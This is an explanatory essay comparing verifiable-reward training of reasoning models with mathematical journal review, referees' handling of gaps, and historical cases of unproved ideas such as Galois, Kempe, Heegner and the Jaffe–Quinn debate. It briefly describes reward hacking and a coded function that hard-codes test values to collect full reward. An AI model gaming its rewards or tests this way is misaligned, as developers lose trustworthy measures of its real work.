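# Verifiable rewards and research instinct: what mathematical peer review shows about training AI to reason

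## What verifiable rewards, journal review and research instinct are

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by having a program check each answer and rewarding the model only if the check succeeds. It is a central technique behind "reasoning models", which write out long workings before they answer. Mathematics journals apply a superficially similar standard when they publish finished, correct proofs. Mathematicians have long argued about how that standard affects good ideas that nobody has proved yet, and the same worry now applies to AI training.

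One contest-style problem is to find the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026. Since 7⁴ = 2401, the last two digits repeat every four powers. Dividing 2026 by 4 leaves remainder 2, so the answer is 7² = 49. Suppose a model works out the repeating pattern, but then keeps rechecking its arithmetic and hits its length limit before it states a number. It scores 0, the same as a model that prints "17" with no working.

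Suppose a mathematician submits a paper with a promising new strategy but a gap in the middle of the proof. The editor sends it to referees, specialists who read the argument and recommend whether to publish, and the journal will not print it until somebody fills the gap. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 mathematicians to grade AI-written proofs of ten research problems roughly as a journal would. When a proof had a gap, the referee had to decide whether a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone needing to review the fix. If so, the proof needed "minor revisions" and passed. If not, it needed "major revisions" or was rejected. On two of the ten problems, the best submission needed "major revisions" and so did not pass, even though the referees thought its approach was potentially viable.

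### The reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. A system acts and receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure then makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. For a language model each action is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word. One complete try at a problem, from first word to final answer, is an attempt (the papers usually say "rollout"). The verifier is whatever issues the verdict on the attempt. Writing *x* for the problem and *y* for the attempt, the verifiable reward is

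$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the check passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, uses a constant α in place of the 1 but defines success the same way.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this reward as zero for every token before the last, so the total reward for an attempt is the reward at the end. Training aims to maximise the expected total. When the total can only be 1 or 0, this is the probability that an attempt passes the check. That probability is the core of the objective, though developers often add other terms, such as a bonus for putting the answer in the required format.

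DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method popular. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe first training a version called R1-Zero. Its accuracy rewards depended on the final result and put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Its single-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

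In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. That prediction serves as the reward. RLVR, as *Tulu 3* defined it, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. Nathan Lambert, who helped coin the term RLVR, illustrates the difference in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with a request to explain opportunity cost. Scoring the reply means judging its clarity, completeness and helpfulness, none of which has an answer key.

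Most reasoning models go through both kinds of training. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and a reward model for general helpfulness. They trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, and another language model, rather than people, picked the better response in each pair. So "human preference" can be a loose description of what a reward model has learned. They used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

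### Four kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier matches answers. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. It puts its final answer in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting, and a short script extracts the answer and compares it with 77. If they match, the reward is 1, however the model got there. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that a script that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers and so fail a correct one, which is called a wrong rejection.

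For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on inputs with known outputs. In Lambert's example, the model has to write a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number, and the tests check it at 0, 1 and 10, where the correct values are 0, 1 and 55. The program usually has to pass every test to earn a reward of 1, though some developers give credit in proportion to the number of tests passed. Because tests only sample a program's behaviour, they can lead to wrong acceptances, such as giving the full reward to a function that hard-codes those three values and returns nonsense for every other input.

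A proof assistant such as Lean is stricter. It checks a proof in a formal language step by step and accepts only steps that follow. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, used Lean to train AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. AlphaProof proposes a tactic, a small program that advances the proof by one step, and Lean runs it and returns the goals that remain. The process ends in a proof, a disproof or a timeout. AlphaProof loses a point for every tactic, which favours short proofs, so the reward is not literally 1 or 0. To get enough problems, the team had a language model translate about 1 million of them from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. The translations did not have to be faithful, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a garbled statement.

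Most mathematicians, however, write in prose, which Lean cannot check, and a theorem has no final number to match. Developers can instead use another model as the grader. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had experts score a sample of proofs and trained a grader to reproduce the scores: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for fatal errors or "critical gaps". A proof with a good idea but a serious gap therefore still gets 0. They then trained a second model to write proofs that the grader would score highly. Part of their motive was that answer matching rewards a model even when it reaches the right number by bad reasoning.

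Rewards from this last kind of verifier are only borderline "verifiable." The verifier is a model trained to score work that no program can check exactly, so it resembles the reward model in RLHF. But the grader is trained to match an expert's verdict on whether a proof is valid, while a preference model is trained to predict which of two responses somebody liked better. Gupta and Joshi define model-based verifiers more narrowly, as models that compare a response with a trusted reference, but the DeepSeekMath-V2 grader has no reference solution and works from written scoring rules.

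### Why training flows to checkable tasks

No panel of referees could judge five million attempts, but a program can do it at almost no cost, and it always gives the same verdict on the same attempt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook on this stage of training, advises developers to make a task verifiable if at all possible, and acknowledges that most of its example tasks were chosen partly because they could be checked.

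The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this observation into a general claim. Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. Other tasks run the opposite way: anyone can propose a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, and it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. According to verifier's law, the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and the two rise in proportion. Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions:

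- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions to the same problem by how good they are, instead of merely sorting them into right and wrong.

People can also make a task more verifiable by writing an answer key or a thorough test suite in advance, so that a slow check becomes a fast one.

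Pass-or-fail rewards do not meet the fifth condition. Wei replies that averaging over many problems gives a continuous number. That number measures a model's overall performance but cannot be used to rank two failed attempts at the same problem.

"Law" overstates what is an observed regularity plus a forecast. Wei's main evidence is that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks people have set for it, and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to check. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so this evidence comes from a sample already selected for ease of checking. There is more direct support for the weaker claim that developers put their training effort into tasks they can check. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on checkable problems. Where no reliable signal existed, Guo and colleagues used human-written examples and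 ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps, and they describe scaling it further on such tasks as an open challenge. Wei expects a "jagged edge" as a result, with AI much stronger on tasks that are easy to verify.

The choice of a research problem is a good deal closer to the diet than to the Sudoku.

### Research instinct

Research instinct, or research taste, is the ability to tell, before there is a proof, which questions, definitions and approaches are worth pursuing. In *First Proof*, the first round of the refereeing project above, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) call proving well-formed statements the final and best-specified stage of research, after choosing questions and building theories in which they can be answered. They give the example of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved only after William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about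 geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a dynamics for how such objects change.

The second round's examples are smaller, and they are easier to follow because the organisers asked contributors to state in advance what was new in their proofs. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov supplied a question about weighted sums of random zeros and ones. Their proof contains a nontrivial technical argument, but they rate it below noticing that the question is connected to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a statement about how many subsets of a list of numbers have a nonnegative sum. Once they had seen the connection, they knew where to look. Sucharit Sarkar contributed a definition of a new kind of geometric complex. He says the hard part is understanding what the definition represents, and that the properties then follow fairly easily.

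*Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (2026), a case study of an AI system's long project on a constant from functional analysis, makes the idea more operational by separating "research judgement" from technical execution. A project's state at any moment consists of its goals, what is established and what is conjecture, the approaches that failed, and the gaps still open. Judgement is choosing what to do next from that state, and execution is doing it.

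Research instinct is different from correctness, which is a property of a finished argument. A referee can confirm every line of a proof without learning why anyone expected the approach to work, and a long series of valid deductions can fail to produce anything useful. Instinct can also be wrong, so one failed hunch is weak evidence that a person's instinct is poor. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes intuition as a guide that takes mathematicians quickly to promising regions of a vast space of possibilities but can make them miss important patterns that aren't intuitive.

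Importance is another separate quality. It is how much difference a result would make if it were true, and journals often assess it separately by asking for quick opinions before anyone checks the proofs. It is harder to separate from research instinct when choosing problems, since a question is hardly worth years of work if nobody would care about the answer. But a problem can be important and hopeless, and its importance doesn't show which approach to try. For example, nobody could have learned from the fame of the Poincaré conjecture that they should study Hamilton's dynamics.

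Agreement with colleagues is a tempting substitute for all this because researchers can measure it. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark for language models, defines taste descriptively, as the problems and methods that a research community goes on to choose, and tests how well models predict those choices. The paper states that a close match does not by itself imply better research. Mathematicians tend to use different terms. John von Neumann wrote in *The Mathematician* (1947) that their criteria for selecting work, and for judging its success, are "mainly aesthetical".

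Comparing the verifier, the referee and this kind of judgement raises three questions. The first is what a reward for success alone misses when an attempt contains a useful lemma but no answer. The second is how far journal review is a fair comparison, since a referee reads an argument and writes a report while an answer matcher compares two strings. The third is what happens to a model when it is trained on millions of verdicts from a check that covers only part of what its developers wanted.

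## How a mathematics journal decides on a paper

A mathematics journal has to decide whether a paper's result matters and whether its proof is right. Leading journals now judge importance first, which can take a few minutes, before checking the proof, which can take weeks.

The fullest evidence on how mathematics journals decide comes from two studies by the sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen, *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (2023) and *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2023), both based on the same 95 interviews. Eighty-seven of the interviewees were mathematicians who had edited journals, most of them at some point as editor-in-chief or managing editor. The other eight worked for publishers. Greiffenhagen also collected documents from the interviewees, including 120 quick opinions on papers' importance, 100 technical reports on their proofs and 50 emails.

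The sample overrepresents prestigious journals. Of the 111 journals the editors talked about, 70 ranked in the top quarter of a standard list, partly because editors of good journals were more likely to reply. Greiffenhagen had no access to any journal's archive, so the acceptance rates in these studies are editors' impressions. The studies are a good guide to how senior mathematicians run prestigious journals, but a weaker guide to lower-ranked journals.

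Suppose a recent PhD graduate has proved a new theorem in topology. She posts her 40-page paper on arXiv, the free server where most mathematicians first see new work, and submits it to one of these journals.

### The quick opinion

A handling editor looks at the paper first and can reject it immediately. One editor told Greiffenhagen that they rejected 70 or 80% of submissions on their own, and another put the figure at 5%. Editors reject only plainly unsuitable work at this stage, so the topology paper moves on. But the editor may not be able to judge how good it is, even if they are a topologist. One topologist estimated that 95% of the topology papers they handled fell outside their real expertise.

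The editor asks one or more senior mathematicians who know the area for a quick opinion, usually making clear that they are not being asked to referee the paper. In a standard email, one editor asks whether the results would justify publication "assuming that all the proofs are correct and clearly written", and experts often put the same condition in their answers.

One editor expects an expert to spend between one and five minutes judging a paper's significance, while another thought half an hour was enough to get a really good idea of it. The expert reads the introduction, where authors state the main theorem and usually sketch the proof, and skims the rest. Skimming is less risky because the expert has often seen the work already, on arXiv or at a seminar. Some experts do more. One reported trying to reprove the theorem with familiar tools, failing, and concluding that the authors had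 found something new.

Mathematicians use the names of journals as a scale for rating papers, because "excellent" means different things to different people. An expert will write that a paper looks nice enough for one journal but is clearly not at the level of another. Editors describe their own standards this way too, for example as "just below Duke Math Journal". Mathematicians are generally scornful of impact factors, which rank journals by citations, but they still share a ranking of journals, or at least behave as if they do.

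Experts judge a paper's methods as well as its theorems. One editor recalled an expert who thought a paper by some famous authors was good, but that they should find a more interesting application for their method. A good idea can therefore help a paper at this stage, provided it comes with a result.

Journals began to separate the two judgements in the early 2000s, when there were too many submissions for the people able to referee them. Before that, an author might wait months or years for a report and then learn that the theorem was not interesting enough. Fast rejections are easier on authors, but they also mean that an author loses little time by trying a top journal with a paper it will probably reject, so more people try. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees received three requests for quick opinions during a one-hour interview. *The trouble with "Quick Opinions"*, a mathematician's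 complaint about the practice, describes how it spread from the *Annals of Mathematics* and the *Duke Mathematical Journal* to dozens of middle-ranking journals.

A paper's chances of acceptance after a favourable opinion depend on the journal. At some journals, the editors more or less accept the paper in advance, provided the proof is correct, and they put its chances at 80 to 90%. At others, the chances are still below half, because the referee who checks the proof also reassesses the paper's importance. Greiffenhagen could not get statistics on this. *Statistics of the Journal as of May 2025* (2025) gives some for TheoretiCS, a journal in the neighbouring field of theoretical computer science that has a formal two-phase review. It had accepted 16 of the 42 papers it received in 2023, and one was still in the second phase, where the editors expect to accept the papers that remain. Its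 rejections usually come at the end of the first phase, so it seems to resemble the journals where a favourable opinion gives a paper an 80 to 90% chance.

Authors learn very little from an unfavourable opinion. One editor said that in the vast majority of rejections, the only reason to pass on was the experts' sense that the paper was not a landmark. Authors sometimes write back to ask how a journal can reject a paper without a referee's report.

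Most of the editors thought the system was fair, or at least unavoidable. A few worried that it was superficial, because the most important part of a very technical paper can be in the details, which someone reading only the introduction would miss. Only one mentioned that a famous name or university might sway the expert.

### Checking the proof

The topology paper gets two favorable opinions, and its editor then needs someone to read it carefully. The experts who gave those opinions often suggest referees, usually younger mathematicians, since senior ones tend to say they are too busy. Most papers get a single referee, though papers submitted to top journals or containing especially striking results may get two or more.

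The reason is how much work refereeing takes. Greiffenhagen's interviewees typically spent eight to ten hours on a paper, compared with a reported two to six hours in other disciplines. One thought 50 hours was not unusual, and another remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. A mathematics referee can in principle work through the whole argument again, because all or nearly all of it is on the page, while a referee in an experimental science has to trust that the apparatus worked as described.

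Few referees check a proof line by line. They look for its overall structure and then for the hardest steps. One referee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, having thought about the problem long enough to know where the difficulty had to be. If a step uses a standard technique in a standard way, the referee may accept it without checking the details. Referees spend much more time on suspicious steps, such as a conclusion that seems too strong for the tools or a passage where the writing suddenly becomes vague. They often catch a mistake because a small lemma doesn't fit with what they already believe about the area, and they work out what is wrong with it only afterwards.

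This way of reading is efficient, but it is most likely to miss errors where everything looks plausible. One interviewee admitted to reading the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, finding it excellent, and simply believing the second part.

Referees also know who wrote the paper, because review in mathematics is typically single-blind. They read a newcomer's work, like the topologist's, more strictly than the work of someone whose theorems have held up for years. Editors defended this as a way to ration scrutiny, and one said the process would break down if every paper had to meet the same standard. Trust covers an author's own specialty and weakens outside it, and mathematicians known for sloppiness get extra scrutiny. But this trust can fail badly. *A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?* (Bordg, 2021) quotes the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, who took up computer proof checking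 after mistakes in his own work went unnoticed for years. He observed that hardly anyone checks a trusted author's technical argument in detail if it is hard to follow and resembles arguments known to be right.

Referees' reports vary in thoroughness. Some referees certify that everything is correct, while others say they did not check every detail but are comfortable with the overall structure. Some reports cover only the first half of the paper. An editor who has already kept the author waiting for months may grudgingly publish on the basis of such a report. All the interviewees agreed that the author is mainly responsible for a mistake, though one editor held the author 100% responsible and the referee 85%.

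### Gaps, and questions to the author

Referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a result. Far more often, they get stuck on a missing step. Every published proof omits routine steps, because a proof that included them all would be too long to follow. An omission becomes a problem only when a competent reader can't fill it in. Even then, the referee may not know whether the author made an error or was just too brief. One referee wrote, "The proof has a gap (see below); I don't know how serious it is."

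The editor passes such questions to the author, who can often answer them by writing the argument out more carefully. In one case the referee read the revised version and could no longer see what the objection had been. Sometimes, though, the author's repair forces changes elsewhere in the paper, which may open a new gap. After two or three rounds the referee loses patience, and the editor may drop the paper even though no one has shown that the theorem is false.

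Sometimes a referee's question reveals a real gap in the proof. While refereeing Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, Nick Katz sent Wiles frequent emails asking for clarification, and Wiles answered them easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had attended Wiles's lecture course on the proof without noticing the flaw. Wiles eventually repaired the proof, but some authors cannot repair theirs and withdraw the paper.

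A review can also reach a stalemate when the author is sure of the proof and the referee is not, but the referee can't point to a mistake. One editor kept asking for quick opinions on a paper and got no replies. Somebody at a party explained that the specialists doubted the result but had not found anything wrong with it yet.

### The board's decision and the wait

At many top journals the handling editor can only recommend acceptance, and an editorial board makes the decision in a meeting or by a vote. Board members see the quick opinions and who gave them, and both matter to the decision. Greiffenhagen notes that the opinions reaching the board are mostly favourable, because a handling editor can usually reject a paper without consulting anyone.

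Some journals involve the board earlier. At the *Journal of the London Mathematical Society*, a group of editors discusses the experts' advice before any full review, and the section editor then decides whether the paper should have one, according to the society. Section editors there can also accept papers.

That journal is fairly quick. Its median time to a first decision in 2025 was 38 days, and an accepted paper had typically waited 265 days, according to the London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS* (2025). *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?* (Goldman, 2026) cites American Mathematical Society figures that show longer median waits for acceptance, 12.2 months at *Advances in Mathematics* and 17 months at the *Annals of Applied Probability*. Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, editors who have not reached a decision after a year should write to the author, explain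 the delay and offer to release the paper.

### What happens to unfinished work

The experts rate the theorem and the method as they stand, and no one in the process has to ask what the paper could become. Greiffenhagen contrasts this with sociology, where referees often send a detailed plan for revision and some young authors submit rough drafts in the hope of getting one. A sociologist can change how much the same findings matter by reframing them. Greiffenhagen heard of nothing similar in mathematics and found it hard to imagine what it would involve, since improving a paper's wording doesn't change its main theorem.

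Editors behave as if a paper's level is fixed. When they narrowly reject a paper from one journal, they may offer to publish it unchanged in another journal they work for, based on the same referee reports.

Suppose the topologist had a promising strategy but was missing the middle of the proof. A quick opinion wouldn't help her, because it assumes the proof is correct, and the referee would get stuck at the gap. A generous referee might suggest how to fill it, but that isn't really the referee's job. The International Mathematical Union's *Best Current Practices for Journals* lists a referee's obligations as first to the editors, then to the mathematical public, and then to the authors.

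A mathematician who cannot prove her original goal does better to cut the paper down to what she can prove. A lemma or special case with a complete proof is a finished theorem, and there are journals for it even if it falls far short of that goal. One editor described the top journals as printing only solutions to major unsolved problems, with several tiers of good journals beneath them. Journals therefore reward partial progress, though less than a full solution, once someone has turned it into a smaller complete result. An approach that has not yet produced a proof is much harder to place on this scale.

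Most rejected papers fail because, as one editor put it, "they're not interesting enough", and not because of mistakes or incomplete proofs. The biggest filter at a leading journal is therefore the taste of senior mathematicians, applied to finished work, and an answer matcher has no equivalent. Rejections are a poor measure of how much research the demand for proof keeps out of journals. Mathematicians know the rule and mostly don't submit what they cannot prove, so ideas that stalled halfway usually never reach a journal.

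Reputation can soften the rule a little. One editor told Greiffenhagen that a paper by someone with a record of interesting mathematics would be of some interest even if it contained a technical mistake, an allowance that a new PhD could not count on.

### What review adds, and what comes later

Greiffenhagen and Goldman both use a list of five functions of journals by Michael Clarke, a writer on scholarly publishing. Journals spread results, record who found them first, validate the work, filter it for busy readers and give authors a line on their CV, which Clarke calls designation. In mathematics, arXiv has taken over the first two. The editors most often talked about careers when asked what journals are for today.

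Goldman, a mathematician at the French research agency CNRS, thinks designation is the only function the system still serves, and that this doesn't justify saving it. In Goldman's view, specialists hear about important papers long before a journal accepts them, and many referees skim the introduction and then write a hasty report. Goldman would now trust a language model's audit over a human's, including Goldman's own. Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, gives journals slightly more credit, since a person has, hopefully, read the paper and suggested improvements, but doubts that this can last. The number of mathematics papers on arXiv rose from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August, and the number of qualified referees did not rise with it.

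Greiffenhagen's editors spoke before any of this, and they valued the checking more highly. One said that review adds "a bit of certainty", and another considered a refereed paper orders of magnitude more reliable than a preprint, though nobody claimed that publication guarantees a correct proof. Some refuse to publish a paper that depends on a result no journal has yet accepted. The editors were less confident about lower-ranking journals, where several suspected that referees check very little.

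Some checking now happens before a journal sees the paper. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol searched for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 mathematics papers on arXiv. It reported major errors in about 6% of them. Among 137 papers from August and September 2026, the rate was 1.5%, or only two papers. A likely explanation is that authors had begun to run such checks before posting. Because these are preprints, the figures measure errors in what referees receive, not how many errors referees miss. A search for counterexamples also cannot detect a broken proof of a true theorem.

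One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had a paper accepted by *Inventiones Mathematicae*, one of the most prestigious journals, and then, while correcting the printer's proofs, found a fatal mistake that the referee had missed. The author withdrew the paper, and two years later somebody else proved that the result was correct.

According to one interviewee, errors in a published paper are usually found by its own authors. Otherwise, they tend to surface when other mathematicians try to use a result or prove it another way. Confidence in a theorem grows as people build on it without running into problems, while mistakes in a paper that nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules allow for this. Before it awards the million dollars it offers for each of seven famous problems, a solution must be published, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around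 the world must generally accept it.

Mathematicians do not always accept a proof after a journal publishes it. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted a series of papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a central problem in number theory. A refereed journal published them in 2021, when Mochizuki was its chief editor. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had already argued that the papers do not contain a proof. Two years after publication, Greiffenhagen wrote that some mathematicians accepted the proof, others thought it flawed, and many were still withholding judgement.

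## Mathematical ideas that were valuable before they were proved

Ideas that never reach a journal leave almost no record, so arguments about what mathematics loses by insisting on proof tend to rest on a few famous stories. The most famous is about Évariste Galois, who was 19 when the Paris Academy of Sciences declined to approve his memoir on equations in July 1831. He was deeply involved in republican politics and died after a duel the following May. The memoir became the foundation of what is now called Galois theory.

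### Galois and his referee

Galois wanted to know which equations are soluble by radicals, meaning by a formula that uses only arithmetic and taking roots, as the quadratic formula does. His referees concentrated on one theorem, about equations of prime degree that do not split into simpler equations with rational coefficients. Galois claimed that such an equation is soluble by radicals exactly when all its solutions can be calculated by arithmetic from any two of them.

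Siméon Denis Poisson, who wrote the report for himself and Sylvestre Lacroix, illustrated the theorem with the cubic. The roots of x³ + ax² + bx + c = 0 add up to −a, so if two of them are r₁ and r₂, the third is −a − r₁ − r₂. The cubic therefore meets Galois's condition, and there is a formula for its roots.

Poisson wrote that the reasoning in Galois's general proof was neither clear enough nor developed enough for the two academicians to judge whether it was correct. He also doubted that the theorem would be much use even if it were true, because it is hard to find out whether an equation's roots are related in this way without already knowing them. He wanted a test that could be run on the coefficients. He also suspected an overlap with the work of Niels Henrik Abel, a Norwegian mathematician who had died in 1829 and left hints of a similar result. *Galois Got his Gun* (2011) suggests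 that confusion about what Abel had achieved made it hard for the academicians to judge Galois's originality. Poisson ended by proposing to wait until Galois published his whole theory, since the parts of a theory are often easier to grasp together.

Historians now judge Poisson's report less harshly than they once did. Neumann (2015), in *The Mathematical Writings*, an edition of Galois's papers, calls it "a model of good refereeing" and quotes the algebraist Jacques Tits, who said he would have come close to the same opinion. The historian René Taton, in *Présence d'Évariste Galois 1811-1832*, a 1982 collection from the French mathematics teachers' association APMEP, reads the report as a request for clarification, softening his own harsher verdict of 1947. The gaps were real, and Galois himself wrote beside one proof that something in it needed completing and that he did not have the time.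 Poisson pencilled beside a lemma that the proof was insufficient but the lemma was true, because it followed from work Joseph-Louis Lagrange had published decades earlier, and Neumann thinks he was right about that too.

Poisson's worse mistake was to treat the theorem on equations of prime degree as the memoir's purpose, when it was one application of a general theory of how an equation's roots can be rearranged. The modern theory of groups grew partly out of that general theory, so it hardly matters that the theorem gives no convenient test on the coefficients.

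In the *Preface written in Sainte Pélagie*, the prison where he spent much of his last year, Galois complained that Poisson had merely said he did not understand the memoir. Galois corrected the manuscript but died before he could publish it. His friend Auguste Chevalier kept the papers and in 1843 gave them to the mathematician Joseph Liouville, who published the memoir in 1846. Neumann's *Introduction* to the edition traces how slowly the memoir spread even after that. In 1870 Camille Jordan published a 667-page treatise that he described as nothing but a commentary on Galois.

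### Ramanujan, Kempe and Heegner

G. H. Hardy, a mathematician at Cambridge, had even less evidence to judge by than Poisson. Early in 1913, Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras without a degree, sent him a letter containing about a hundred formulas and almost no proofs. Hardy went through them with his colleague J. E. Littlewood. Some were already known, and Hardy could prove others, though with more effort than he had expected. A few were unlike anything he had seen, and he concluded that they had to be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them.

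Ramanujan also claimed, wrongly, to have a formula for the number of primes below *x* whose error stayed small however large *x* became. Hardy later blamed the mistake on Ramanujan's ignorance of complex analysis, on which the theory of primes depends. Hardy did not trust everything in the letter equally. He wrote back asking for proofs and arranged for Ramanujan to come to Cambridge.

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published what he believed was a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map with neighbouring countries in different colours. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe removed that country, coloured the rest with four colours and then put it back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a connected chain of countries. This works when the country has four neighbours. When it has five, Kempe sometimes needed two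 swaps at once, and in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that one swap can spoil the other.

The mistake had stood for eleven years and invalidated the proof, but Heawood used the same chains to prove that five colours are always enough. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, they kept Kempe's plan, which was to find a set of arrangements, at least one of which must occur in every map, and show that none of them can occur in a smallest counterexample. They needed a computer to check their set, which had almost two thousand arrangements compared with Kempe's handful.

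Specialists rejected Kurt Heegner's proof even though a journal had printed it. Adding the square root of a negative whole number to the ordinary fractions produces a new number system, and in some of these systems every whole number still factors into primes in only one way. Nine such systems were known, from a list that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. In 1952 Heegner, a German schoolteacher with little standing in the field, published a proof that there are no others. Specialists dismissed it because they thought it relied on an unproved statement in an old textbook. Soon after Heegner died in 1965, Alan Baker and Harold Stark published proofs that were accepted. When Stark and others went back to Heegner's paper, they found that it was essentially correct and that the gap was easy to fill. Referees for *First Proof Second Batch* might have asked for minor revisions to fix a gap like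 that.

An attempt at a proof can also be valuable even if it fails completely. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, mentions one of his own in *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He tried and failed to show that NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, differs from L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory. The attempt led to his theorems on time-space tradeoffs, which show that no method for solving certain problems can both run very fast and use very little memory. Only those theorems appeared in journals. Fortnow also complains about papers whose theorems are whatever the authors' best proof happens to achieve, which is a predictable result of rewarding only what people can finish.

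### The case for strictness

The best-known modern argument for strictness about proof is Jaffe and Quinn's *Theoretical mathematics* (1993). It responded to physicists such as Edward Witten, whose heuristic methods were producing striking new mathematics, and to senior mathematicians who wanted their colleagues to work the same way. Jaffe and Quinn called this unproved work "theoretical", by analogy with theoretical physics, and compared proof to experiment.

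Their central argument is about credit, which mathematicians give only once for a result. Suppose a famous topologist announces a theorem but only sketches the proof. Anyone who spends two years supplying the rest is seen as filling in the details of somebody else's theorem. If the topologist had announced a conjecture instead, that person would have received the credit for proving it. So people stay away, nobody is sure which parts of the sketch are safe to use, and research in the area stalls. Often the missing work is done only much later, by people who come to it from other topics where they can still earn credit.

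Jaffe had experienced this himself. In 1973 two respected mathematicians, Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos, announced a proof that phase transitions occur in quantum field theory, which Jaffe and two colleagues were also trying to prove. When no proof had appeared after two years, Jaffe's group went back to the problem and eventually proved the result in two different ways. A couple of years later, Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement, which had done harm even though their instinct about the result was right.

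Jaffe and Quinn also defend the reliability of the mathematical literature. Papers in the main refereed journals are nearly always sound, so mathematicians can build on them without rechecking everything. They would lose this advantage if even a small share of papers had serious errors. Jaffe and Quinn see a risk to students too, because most successful speculators learned their taste from years of disciplined work, and students who try to skip that work tend to end up manipulating jargon.

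The standard cautionary example is the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which studied shapes defined by polynomial equations in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Jaffe and Quinn describe it as a generation of brilliant speculation that ended in collapse. In 1946 the subject still had such a bad reputation that André Weil felt he had to defend his interest in it.

*Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, a set of fifteen replies by Michael Atiyah and others, complicates that example. The historian Jeremy Gray agrees that the Italian school declined but points out that it came to be seen as lacking rigour only later, largely through Oscar Zariski, who rebuilt the subject. At the time, its work looked like a rich mixture of results and problems, some more secure than others. Saunders Mac Lane, as strict as anyone in the debate, thought the Italians' intuitions had needed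 rigorous new methods and had also encouraged others to develop them. He still ranked Zariski and Alexander Grothendieck, who did much of that work, above any of the Italians. The school's history therefore supports Jaffe and Quinn's point that the repair was long and laborious, but it is weak evidence that mathematics would have been better off without the ideas.

Jaffe and Quinn also accepted speculation, but they wanted authors to label it, writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and to leave a major share of the credit for whoever supplies the proof. Once the wording had changed, journals could publish some papers with incomplete proofs, which would give the topologist with a gap in the middle of her argument somewhere to submit it.

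But labels would not have helped Kempe or Heegner, since both believed they had a proof. Gray makes this objection in general terms and calls the honest mistake the difficult problem. He also worries that if good mathematicians could publish their speculations, they might stop trying their hardest to prove them, and few other people would be more likely to succeed.

Atiyah accepted the distinction between proved and unproved results but disliked the rule about credit. W. V. D. Hodge's proof of his theory of harmonic forms was faulty, and better analysts had to supply correct ones, but mathematicians still honour Hodge because the idea mattered more than the technical failure. René Thom, whom Jaffe and Quinn had used as a cautionary example, mostly accepted their criticism. He wrote that after winning the Fields Medal in 1958 he gave way to his natural tendencies, with "eventually disastrous"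 results. He regretted only that they had not mentioned the ideas that first appeared in his unrigorous papers and that others later made precise.

### Thurston's reply

Another of Jaffe and Quinn's examples was William Thurston, who announced in the 1970s that a large class of three-dimensional spaces, the Haken manifolds, can be cut into pieces that each have a standard geometry. They wrote that he had never fully published the proof of this "geometrization theorem" and that the claim became a roadblock for many people.

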